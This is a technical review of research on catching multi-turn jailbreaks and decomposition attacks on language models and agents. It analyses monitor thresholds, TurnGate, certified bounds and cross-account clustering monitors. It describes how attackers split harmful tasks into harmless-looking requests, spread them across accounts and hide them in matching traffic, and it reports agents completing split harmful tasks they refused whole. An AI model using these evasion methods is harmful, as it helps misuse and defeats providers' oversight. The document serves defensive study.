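The second reason is that tests can only show that $e$ is at least as large as the worst error found so far. The HarmBench classifier in Gao's test of judges changes its verdict when its probability of harm drops below one half. If a reply that still contains the harm counts as a harm of 1, the 21 changed verdicts show that $e$ is more than 0.5 for that classifier. With $H = 1$ and $L = 0.2$, the highest safe threshold is then below 0.3, and a stronger attack could push it lower. Yet the reported figures imply that the classifier already flagged about 16% of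 the harmless replies at its usual threshold of one half. (Those replies were answers to harmful requests, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.)

Retraining can change the order in which the score ranks cases, which recalibration can't do. The readout that Luo and colleagues trained on outcomes ranked most successful attacks above failed ones. Its AUROC for success was 0.930 on familiar kinds of rewording, but fell to 0.875 on a kind left out of training and to 0.725 on WildJailbreak, where a simple word-frequency model reached 0.651. Earlier research that Luo's team cite found that such readouts can do worse than chance on unfamiliar families of attack.

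## Does harm rise in steps small enough to catch?

Even with a faithful score, a monitor can raise the alarm too late if a single reply does most of the harm. The proof for thresholds fails once $L$, the most that harm can grow between two checks, is as large as the operator's limit $H$. $L$ is small if harm builds up a little with each reply and large if it arrives all at once.

### A jump at the last piece

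Suppose a harmful project needs five pieces of information, and any four are useless without the fifth. A user obtains one piece per reply. The conversation changes smoothly, since each message stays close to the subject of the one before and each reply adds about as much information as the last. But the replies' combined usefulness to the project stays at zero through the fourth reply and jumps at the fifth.

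| Pieces obtained | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that counts pieces | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Usefulness for the project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If harm means usefulness and $H = 1$, then $L$ is also 1, and $H - L - e$ does not allow a threshold above zero. A score that tracked usefulness perfectly would stay at 0 for four replies. A monitor that checks replies after they are sent would raise an alarm only after the user had everything.

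The score that counts pieces does better, although it describes the harm less accurately. It never falls below the harm, and it rises by only 0.2 at a time, so a threshold of 0.8 stops the user after the fourth piece. A developer can therefore restore the guarantee by scoring progress towards the harm instead of the harm itself. But this also stops harmless users who want four of the pieces for other reasons. The developer also has to know what the pieces are and which ones the attacker already has. If the attacker knows two pieces from a textbook, the third reply completes the project at a score of 0.6, so the threshold would have to be 0.4.

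Another solution is to score each reply before the user sees it. Let $s_k$ cover the conversation including the reply that the assistant is about to send, and suppose it falls at most $e$ below the harm that would exist after sending. Every reply that passes then leaves the harm below $\tau + e$, so the operator needs only

$$\tau \le H - e.$$

The margin $L$ is gone and harm may jump by any amount, but the score must jump at the same reply as the harm. In the example, the monitor must detect that the fifth reply completes the set, even though it looks no worse than the other four.

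Ma and colleagues instead rely on harm rising in small steps. THRD checks a reply only after sending it, on the grounds that one partly helpful reply is rarely a complete safety violation. That holds for the first four replies in the example, but the fifth is a complete violation.

### How safety changed during recorded conversations

True harm is hard to measure reply by reply, so researchers usually measure how safe each reply is. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns, in English and Chinese. People wrote the user's side of each dialogue, steering one of three models towards an unsafe reply with one of seven kinds of attack. The tested models then answered within these dialogues, and a language model rated their replies from 1 to 10. The paper reports turn-by-turn ratings only for attacks that use misleading arguments. Under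 these attacks, safety fluctuated over the first three turns and fell markedly after the fourth.

This apparent jump may only reflect how people wrote the dialogues. The history was fixed in advance, so the fall may mark the turn where the writers tended to make their harmful request. The later averages also come only from the longer dialogues.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used an attacking model that responded to its target's replies. The attacker pursued five harmful goals against each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, for up to ten rounds per conversation. Three judges rated each reply from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full help, and an attack succeeded if the median rating reached 4. Four of the 15 attacks succeeded. Three of those received a 5 in the first round, and the fourth rose from 1 to 4 between the first and second rounds.

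None of the successes built up gradually. In the other 11 conversations, the ratings varied at first and then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds 6 to 10. If anything, sustained pressure made the refusals more consistent.

Fifteen conversations, one for each combination of goal and model, are very little evidence. The attacker was also weak. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single messages, and in longer trial runs it drifted from its goal and began writing polite thanks. A more capable attacker might have made progress in the later rounds. The judges also saw only the current reply, so they could not have noticed if several acceptable replies were harmful together.

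Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed conversations for much longer and found a steady decline. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, for specialized medical advice and for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard 4 labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The researchers ran 2,500 conversations of 51 replies for each of the six combinations of model and request.

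At the first reply, 85% to 100% of answers were safe, depending on the combination. By the 51st, only 15% to 44% were. In a separate experiment that covered every branch of shorter conversations, with two alternatives at each message, 38% to 61% were safe at the sixth reply, so much of the decline came early.

The average can fall gradually even if every conversation switches from safe to unsafe at a single reply, as long as the switch comes at different points in different conversations. Salmani and Lewis report rates for groups of conversations, which fit either a gradual rise in harm within each conversation or a sudden one.

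They also plotted the labels for both sides of the conversation. The share of safe messages from the simulated user generally rose over time, while the share of safe replies fell. A monitor that looked only at the user's messages for a rising trend in harm would have seen the opposite. (Salmani and Lewis caution that a message labelled safe can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly.)

### Many turns or many tries

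Long attacks may succeed mainly because they give the attacker more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% for single-turn attacks and 86% for attacks of five turns, and attributes the increase to the attacker's ability to adapt. But if an attacker made five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time without any adaptation.

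This doesn't prove that adaptation was useless, because requests differ. If a model always granted 35% of the requests and never granted the rest, repetition would gain nothing, and the rise to 86% would need another explanation. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes more generally that one multi-turn attack may outperform another because of better prompts, better decisions about when to change course, or just a larger search budget. The number of turns an attack needs can also depend on its design. In *PsychJail* (2026), the median successful attack took one turn on each of the four models, but the developers had rewarded the attacker for succeeding early.

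The results of Salmani and Lewis contradict the simplest version of this account, in which every reply has the same chance of being unsafe. If that were true, the share of safe replies would be as high at the 51st reply as at the first. It fell by more than half in all six combinations, so something about the conversation changed the odds. The experiment cannot isolate the cause, because the conversation's length, the repeated requests and the model's own earlier concessions all grew together. The hostile context may also have influenced the classifier's labels.

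Differences in length can also make warning signals look far better than they are. In the working paper *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tested whether the path of a conversation predicts if an attack will succeed. They generated 7,525 escalating attacks of up to eight turns on four models. They converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar wording or meaning close together, and trained classifiers on features of the path, such as its length and how sharply it moved. The classifiers separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.991.

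Nearly all of this came from the number of turns. Successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight, so a classifier only had to distinguish short conversations from long ones. Removing the number of turns from the features left the AUROC unchanged, because total path length contained almost the same information.

Ozmen and Majumdar then compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least six turns. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, and it was 0.61 with only the first two turns, so some early signal remains, but it is weak. The comparison also leaves out most of the successful attacks, since the reported figures imply that only about 640 of some 5,200 lasted at least six turns. And because all the conversations were attacks, the test does not show whether the signal would distinguish an attack from harmless use.

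The longer conversations here are the failed attacks, unlike in CoSafe, where attacks could be identified by their length. A rule that adds up evidence without limit would therefore tend to give its highest scores to attacks that did no harm.

A monitor can try to catch an attack by looking for a rising trend in harm, as part of Jin's HoneyRoute does, but whether this works depends on how the harm develops. If harm builds steadily, the trend appears before the harm reaches the limit, and the monitor has time to act. If harm jumps, the monitor has to track something else that rises beforehand, such as the number of pieces the user has collected. If long attacks succeed through repeated tries, there may be no trend at all, because each attempt looks about as suspicious as the last.

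Against repeated tries, it works better to add up evidence or to end the session at the first alarm. Suppose each attempt has a 35% chance of drawing a harmful reply and, independently, a 50% chance of raising an alarm that ends the session before the reply goes out. With $d$ for the chance of an alarm, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{1-(1-q)(1-d)} = \frac{0.175}{0.675} \approx 26\%.$$

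An attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed without the monitor. The monitor limits the chance of success in one session to at most 26%, however long the attacker keeps trying, but the attacker may be able to open another session.

None of the three studies of recorded conversations shows the slow, steady rise within individual conversations that a trend detector needs. ADVERSA's few successes came suddenly, and the smooth curves of Salmani and Lewis are averages. Developers therefore have little reason to assume that $L$ is small.

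### Finding the reply that completes the harm

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor for harm that jumps. Their system, TurnGate, reads the conversation so far together with the reply that the assistant is about to send, and either passes the reply or blocks it. It looks for the first reply that would give a capable person enough information to carry out a harmful goal $g$:

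$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the conversation up to and including the proposed reply at turn $t$, and $\mathrm{Suff}$ equals 1 if that conversation contains enough information for the goal. If the conversation never reaches that point, $t^*$ is infinite. The definition depends on the replies as well as the requests, because the same questions may be harmless if the assistant answers only in general terms.

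To create training data, the team chose 400 harmful and 400 harmless goals in chemistry and cybersecurity and generated 20 conversations for each. An automated attack program pursued the harmful goals, adapting to the replies it received. After each reply, a language model judged whether the conversation now contained enough information to achieve the goal. The first reply judged to meet this condition ended the conversation and supplied the label $t^*$. The harmless conversations used similar technical vocabulary so that TurnGate could not rely on suspicious words alone.

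The researchers first trained TurnGate, a small language model with four billion parameters, to pass every reply before $t^*$ and block the one at $t^*$. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct passes and blocks and penalizing it for missing $t^*$, blocking too early or interrupting a harmless conversation.

The team tested TurnGate and other monitors on goals that had not appeared in training. The first three columns of figures give shares of the harmful conversations.

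| Monitor | Missed | Blocked too early | Blocked at the right reply | Harmless conversations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 83.4% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 84.0% |
| Same base model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's requests | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 64.8% |
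| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Llama Guard 3 caught almost none of the attacks, even though it received both the conversation and the proposed reply. The model trained on whole-conversation labels missed fewer attacks than TurnGate but interrupted 39% of harmless conversations. Labels for individual replies therefore helped mainly by letting the monitor wait longer before blocking.

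Reinforcement learning cut the miss rate by about 20 percentage points. Roughly two thirds of that improvement came from blocking too early, and the rest from blocking at the right reply. For security, an early block is a success, like stopping the user in the example at the third or fourth piece. But TurnGate also interrupted about one in six harmless conversations. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because Shen's team chose harmless conversations that resembled the attacks.

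The researchers also let the attack program work against TurnGate directly. After a block, the program could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another route. It succeeded on 26% of the goals with one round of five attempts and on just under 68% with five rounds, though TurnGate still held up better than the other monitors in this test. If each round independently had a 26% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 78% of the time, so repeated tries alone could account for the increase.

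TurnGate also missed many more attacks in subjects it wasn't trained on. When the researchers trained it only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. When they trained it only on cybersecurity, it missed 41.2% of the chemistry attacks instead of 11.8%. Because a language model supplied the labels, TurnGate learned that model's estimate of what a capable person needs. An attacker who already knows part of the answer may need fewer replies than the labels indicate.

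### A certificate for the whole conversation

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) instead seek a proven lower bound on the probability that a model stays safe for an entire conversation against any attacker from a stated class.

Let $p$ be the lowest probability that the next turn is safe, over all conversations that have been safe so far and all messages the attacker may send. The probability that $k$ turns in a row are safe is a product of $k$ such probabilities, each at least $p$, so it is at least

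$$p^k.$$

With $p = 0.95$, this bound falls to 0.60 for 10 turns and 0.36 for 20. An operator who wanted a bound of at least 0.90 could allow only two turns.

To improve the bound, Liu and colleagues represent a conversation as a point in a space with a safe region, and define its safety margin as its distance to the unsafe region. A system has $(\alpha, \beta)$-safety persistence if, from every safe point and for every permitted message, the probability that the next point is safe and has at least $1-\alpha$ times the current margin is at least $\beta$. The probability of staying safe for $k$ turns is then at least $\beta^k$.

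Persistence improves the bound only if the developer has underestimated $p$. The researchers present it as an improvement whenever $\beta$ is greater than $p$, but $\beta$ is a lower bound on the chance of being safe and also keeping enough margin, so it can't exceed the true value of $p$. In the tests on Llama 2, the estimates were 0.79 for $\beta$ and 0.78 for $p$, which raised the bound over five turns from 0.29 to 0.31.

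Another method in the paper can help more. It divides the safe region into smaller ones and uses separate probabilities for staying within a region and for moving safely to another. In the paper's example, a conversation has 17 turns that stay within a region, each with a 98% chance of remaining safe, and three that move between regions, each with a 70% chance. This gives the whole conversation at least a 24% chance of remaining safe. Applying 70% to all 20 turns would lower that bound to less than 0.1%. The improvement depends on limiting the number of moves, but an attacker who controls the subject of the conversation would want to make many.

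Liu and colleagues also ask when persistence can be derived from simpler properties. Their main assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which here means that a change in a message or reply moves the next point by at most a fixed multiple of that change. They also assume that an ordinary turn moves the conversation only a limited distance, that replies usually stay close to a typical reply, and that the safe region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Together, these assumptions limit how far one turn can usually move the conversation, so persistence follows for points whose margin is larger than that limit.

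This is the bounded-step condition in geometric form, and it has the same weakness. The researchers acknowledge that in many practical settings one turn can move the conversation further than the margin, which makes the bound useless. Small steps can also be enough for a gradual attacker. If the margin is 1.0 and each turn can reduce it by 0.2, five turns may use it up. The theorem requires persistence at every safe point, but these assumptions establish it only where the margin is still large.

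Without some such structure, no better general bound than $p^k$ is possible. The proof uses a system with no memory, in which each turn is safe with probability $p$ whatever the user writes and whatever happened before. The turns are independent, so the probability of $k$ safe turns is exactly $p^k$. Harm in this system comes only from repeated tries, so there is no trend for a detector to find. The proof shows only that such systems can exist. In Salmani and Lewis's experiments, the history did seem to affect safety, but by reducing it.

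The certificate also covers only attackers who change a few characters in each of a set of reference messages, with a limit of five in the main tests. Gradual attacks change what the messages mean, so the certificate does not apply to them. Liu's team did test scripted gradual attacks, and the models stayed safe more often than the certified figure. GPT-4o, for example, stayed safe for all five turns in 78% of trials, compared with a certified 55%. Those results do not guarantee safety against other scripts. For Llama 2 over 20 turns, the certified probability of staying safe was only 2%, even against attackers limited to changing a few characters.

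## How well monitors catch tasks split into harmless-looking requests

A monitor with a faithful score can still miss an attack if part of the attack falls outside what the monitor covers. Decomposition attacks exploit this gap. Their success depends largely on how much the monitor processes at once: a single request, a conversation, everything from one account, or the combined traffic of many accounts.

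### Dividing the work between two models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave the first systematic demonstration of splitting a harmful task between models. The attacker uses a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that rarely refuses anything. Many harmful tasks consist of a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful, so the attacker sends the difficult part to the strong model and does the rest with the weak one.

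One experiment tested whether models could produce working programs with deliberate security flaws, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, wrote a secure program, and Llama 2 70B then added the flaw. This succeeded 43% of the time. Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama succeeded about 3% of the time at most, even when it worked in the same two stages. The gain therefore came from combining the models rather than from splitting the task. GPT-4 judged the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but judging errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

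Opus's part of the work was harmless. It received an ordinary programming request and wrote secure code, as it would for any customer. The total variation distance between attackers' and honest programmers' requests of this kind is close to zero, so the provider could not have caught the attack by reading the requests more carefully.

### An espionage campaign made of small tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, that targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided each operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to separate instances of Claude, each of which saw only its own task. The software kept track of the whole operation and collected the results across sessions.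 The attackers also posed as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences.

Accounts of how Anthropic detected the misuse differ slightly. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic found it by joining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's own report says only that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", after the disguise had held long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. They must have connected many sessions in that time, but it is unclear whether an automated monitor had done so before the first alarm.

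The attackers were also conspicuous because their campaign, at its peak, sent thousands of requests, often several per second. A more patient group could have left much less such evidence.

We can't estimate the detection rate from one detected campaign, because nobody can count the campaigns that went unnoticed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. Those cases were the most notable ones, not a representative sample, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

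### How much an attacker gains

To measure decomposition attacks, researchers need questions that a weak model can't answer and a strong model refuses when asked directly. Otherwise, the attacker could use the weak model alone or ask the strong model without splitting the question. Brown and colleagues found that existing tests fall short on both counts. On WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions without refusing.

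The team therefore developed Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a procedure for generating and filtering harder questions. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, producing 4,800 candidates. The team kept the 4,042 on which several strong models agreed on the answer, then the 1,227 of those that safety-trained Claude models refused, and finally only those that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs. This left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates, and some on cybersecurity. The answer key consists of the answers the strong models agreed on, so a few of them may be wrong.

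Brown's team measures an attack by its uplift, which is the gain over what the attacker could achieve with the weak model alone. If $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of questions that the attacker answers correctly with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model answers correctly by itself, then

$$\text{uplift} = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}.$$

The subtraction matters because anyone can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. The biology figures below are rates before subtraction. The jailbreak column gives the best of four methods.

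| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into parts | Improved splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

GPT-5 scored far below chance when asked directly because it refused nearly every question. Splitting the questions into harmless-looking requests raised the score to 45.3%. If the weak model alone scored 25%, as expected from guessing among four options, the uplift was about 20 percentage points, less than half the raw score.

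Splitting requests helped little against o3-mini, which already answered most of the questions when asked directly. In another test, which used WMDP questions that the target model would answer anyway, splitting gave worse results than asking directly. The attack therefore works by avoiding refusals rather than by improving the answers.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, so a large share of them still looked dangerous. A provider that counted refusals per account would have had plenty of evidence against this attacker, though a more careful attacker might choose questions that the model is less likely to refuse.

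### Scoring the parts, then the user

The same project tested whether a monitor could distinguish requests derived from the 50 refused questions from requests derived from ordinary WMDP questions. This is hard because both kinds of request concern sensitive subjects. Llama Guard 3 reached an AUROC of 0.60 on the split questions, compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. The second test is generous to the monitor, since a real defender seldom has labelled examples from the attacker they are trying to catch.

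Next, the team let the monitor use a user's history. A monitor that reads only a fixed window of the most recent requests, up to about 100, can miss the revealing ones if harmless filler pushes them out of view. The researchers instead built a buffer that keeps the 30 requests with the highest harm scores from histories of up to 400. A language model then reads those 30 together and judges the user. Harmless messages lower a running total such as CUSUM, but they can't remove a suspicious request from the buffer unless they score higher than it does.

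With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUROC rose from 0.71 when scoring single requests to 0.86 when scoring users. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Collecting the right requests is therefore not enough, because the judge must also be able to connect them.

Harmless filler still raised the false-alarm rate considerably for every classifier the team tested. If an attacker sends only five harmful requests, at least 25 of the buffer's 30 places go to harmless ones, and the buffer starts to resemble that of an honest user interested in biology. The researchers also assembled each artificial user's history by sampling prompts, so the test can't show how well the method follows one person's project over several weeks.

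### Split tasks for agents

AI agents can change files and databases, so the parts of a split task may combine in someone else's computer system. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench to test this, with 253 harmful tasks, such as stealing data or tampering with records, in an environment with databases, messaging, file storage and shared code. GPT-4o divided each task into six parts on average. The agents received the parts one at a time and kept no memory of earlier ones, but their changes to the environment remained.

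Three guard models checked each part separately and labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts harmless. The average task has six parts and the guards flagged about 3% of parts, so there were about 0.18 flags per task. At most 18% of the tasks can therefore have contained a flagged part (21% for the strictest guard). At their usual settings, monitors that read one request at a time would miss at least about four fifths of these attacks.

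The agents' own refusals failed in the same way. Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when shown them whole, but only 6% to 17% when shown them in parts. The share of tasks they fully completed rose from at most 3% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused fewer tasks to begin with, and its completion rate rose from 16% to 32%.

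When agents failed to complete split tasks, it was mostly because they made mistakes. Refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of these failures, depending on the agent. Success rates may therefore rise as agents make fewer errors, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than smaller models from the same companies. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. A weak model whose refusals had been removed attempted every task but completed none, so an attacker would have needed a stronger agent's help.

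### Reading the task so far

A monitor can read all the parts of a split task together when they arrive in one conversation. An early abstract, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, reported tests of ready-made language models as monitors on 50 split tasks. The best monitors identified the user's intent correctly up to 86% of the time, but their accuracy dropped sharply when unrelated harmless steps came between the harmful ones. Simple changes to the monitors' instructions did not reliably help.

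A larger study from the ICLR 2026 conference had much more encouraging results. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* introduces a small model with carefully written instructions that judges all the requests so far each time a new one arrives. The researchers tested it on DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks that includes agent tasks, questions and image generation. Attacks that split these tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. The monitor stopped 93% of the attacks, more than Llama Guard 4 or o3-mini did, while reducing cost by 90% and delay by half. The researchers call the defence "surprisingly easy", and it also held up when they inserted many unrelated tasks or used automated attacks.

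Pramod and colleagues tested the idea separately, with agent tasks from the same collection. They turned the tasks into full transcripts and allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. A monitor that read everything so far caught 95.6% of the attacks, and monitors using two versions of the original monitor's instructions caught about 94% and 95%. The detection rate was again high, but a false-alarm rate of 10% is far too high for a service where attacks are rare.

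The timing of the alarms was much worse. Even at the threshold that gave the best timing within the same limit, the monitor's first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task in only 17% of the attacks. Most of the other alarms came too early, partly because the monitor often reacted to the user's message just before the agent committed to anything harmful, which counts as early by definition. A version that judged only the agent's actions raised the figure to 43% and still caught 94% of the attacks. The best method, which extracted the relevant evidence before scoring it, reached 50%.

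Many early alarms came during preparatory steps that did no direct harm, so blocking at that stage will also stop honest users who take the same steps. The transcripts were fixed, so these results do not cover attackers who adapt to the monitor.

These monitors have the advantage of receiving every part in order, but an attacker can prevent this by opening a new account for each part.

### Joining evidence across accounts

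Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built such an attack to test a defence against it. A supervising model, gpt-oss-120b, split difficult cybersecurity exercises into parts that looked like ordinary engineering work and gave them to GPT-5.2 agents without telling them the overall goal. The supervisor solved none of the exercises by itself, but 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A monitor that read one agent's work at a time could take more than twice as many actions to detect this attack as to detect simpler ones.

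The new monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor reads each request in its own context and gives it a harm score from 0 to 1.
2. The system turns the context into an embedding and compares it with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar contexts from all accounts. The context joins a close match or starts a new cluster.
3. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious contexts, without duplicates. The system adds up the highest scores on this list and checks whether enough of them are high.
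4. If the total is high enough, or if the new request is suspicious by itself, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related contexts from other accounts. It then allows or refuses the request.

Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone. Comparing each request with cluster centres also takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation.

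The researchers hid attacks among harmless transcripts from coding agents and web chats, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
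| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

With the heavier traffic, the cross-account monitor raised about half as many false alarms when set to catch 85% of the attacks. It also caught them about 30% earlier. In the slowest cases (the 99th percentile), the number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4. Part of this gain comes from missing fewer attacks, because the researchers scored a missed attack as if the monitor had found it at the end. Even 25 harmful steps may be more than enough to do serious damage.

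### Two months of attempts to evade it

Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and cluster assignments, open new accounts and reset its memory. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions.

The researchers found two main weaknesses. Changes in wording could scatter related requests across neighbouring clusters and delay the review. Ambiguous examples could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, they made the monitor check several related clusters for each request, remove duplicates, and pass only the most suspicious examples to the second model.

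The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which attackers split a task within a single conversation. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which they tried to mislead the second model with false information, such as fake approvals. It was unexpectedly useful against ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak tend to reuse versions of it across accounts, and an ambiguous attempt is easier to recognize next to its earlier versions.

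This test was much tougher than a fixed set of attacks, but the defence changed during it. The figures therefore don't measure how the final version would perform against new attackers who have had time to study it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues accept that someone who works hard to disguise the parts can still hide evidence and complete some of a task.

### Why harmless traffic hides the parts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table shows the cross-account monitor getting worse. With light traffic, it caught over 80% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less, but with ten times as much harmless traffic, it needed a rate of 4.3% to catch 85%. The table does not directly show the advantage narrowing, because it compares the monitors at different false-alarm rates.

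A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that 1% of the harmless contexts in a cluster look suspicious and that an attack adds eight suspicious contexts of its own. In a cluster with 1,000 harmless contexts, about 10 look suspicious, and chance moves this number up or down by about 3. Eight more would stand out. With 10,000 harmless contexts, about 100 look suspicious, give or take 10, so the extra eight disappear into the normal variation. In general, if an attack adds $m$ suspicious contexts to a cluster with $N$ harmless ones, of which a small share $p$ look suspicious, its size relative to chance variation is about

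$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{pN}}.$$

Ten times as much traffic makes the attack about three times harder to detect. The language model in the last step can recover some of the loss because it reads the contexts instead of only counting them. But it receives only the most suspicious contexts, and more traffic makes the attacker's requests less likely to be among them. Smaller clusters would help only if the parts of an attack still ended up in the same cluster.

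Even the heavier test traffic contained one harmful conversation for every 100 harmless ones. A service where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful would have about 100 times as much harmless traffic for each attack, so the test results probably overstate how well a monitor would do if it covered all traffic. The researchers suggest that operators filter the traffic first, but any filter may also remove the parts of an attack that look especially innocent.

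The kind of harmless traffic matters as much as the amount. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* reports tests on 91 programming tasks in which many harmless users asked for exactly the same functions as the attacker. The researchers allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of these matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None of the ten policies tested stopped the attacks within these limits. An adapted version of the clustering approach blocked almost nothing, and every attack succeeded. With a version of the monitor that reads the task so far, 97.6% of attacks still succeeded.

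The researchers gave one policy an unrealistic advantage by labeling exactly which function each request would provide. With a single count for all users, the policy stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the matching harmless requests. With a separate count for each account, it blocked no harmless requests but also stopped no attacks. The labels did not help because they didn't show who would combine the answers.

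*TwinGate* (2026) is a detector that groups requests from untraceable users by their apparent intent. In its developers' tests, TwinGate outperformed three other defences, including a sliding-window monitor with a false-alarm rate above 10%. But in the tests with matching requests, an adapted TwinGate blocked nothing at its calibrated threshold. Other settings that met the limit on matching requests blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic.

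These results are compatible with the success of the cross-account monitor, because the two teams tested different traffic. Brown and Bhargav's team hid hacking exercises among ordinary coding and web tasks, so the attacker's requests had something distinctive in common. The other team deliberately removed any such difference, and acknowledges that its traffic does not show what is common in practice. Real services probably fall between these two cases, and a provider would have to measure how many honest users make the same requests as an attacker. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) usefully reports false alarms separately for ordinary traffic and for harmless traffic that resembles an attack.

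### What a wider view costs

A provider can judge an account by its history only if it keeps that history or a summary of it. A cross-account monitor also compares customers with one another and shows parts of several people's conversations to a second model. It may refuse an honest request partly because of what strangers have written.

Pramod's team describes monitoring as a form of surveillance and measured one of its less obvious drawbacks, which is that monitors can flag conversations in which the agent refused to do harm. For each of 548 harmful transcripts, the team made a version in which the agent refused at the point where it would have taken its first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. No harm followed, but a service that acted on the alarms would interrupt these users or send their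 conversations to human reviewers. An operator might still want to know about these conversations, since a user who is refused may try again.

Providers can make it harder for an attacker to open many accounts by checking identities or requiring payment, but these checks also reduce privacy and exclude some legitimate users. They are less useful when attackers take over existing accounts. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In such a case, a monitor that scores whole accounts would have to separate the thief's requests from the rightful customer's.

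Delay is the easiest of these drawbacks to control. The cross-account monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests, because the second model rarely runs. The other requests take longer, and some of them come from honest users whose work resembles an attack. Checking answers as well as requests takes more time, because the provider must hold back the text until the check is finished or risk sending something it can't take back.

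### What no provider sees

The same set of requests from unlinked accounts may come from several strangers or from one person who will combine the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* proves that the provider cannot distinguish these cases by using more computing power or by computing signals from the requests, such as the model's activations. The provider needs separate evidence about who receives the answers.

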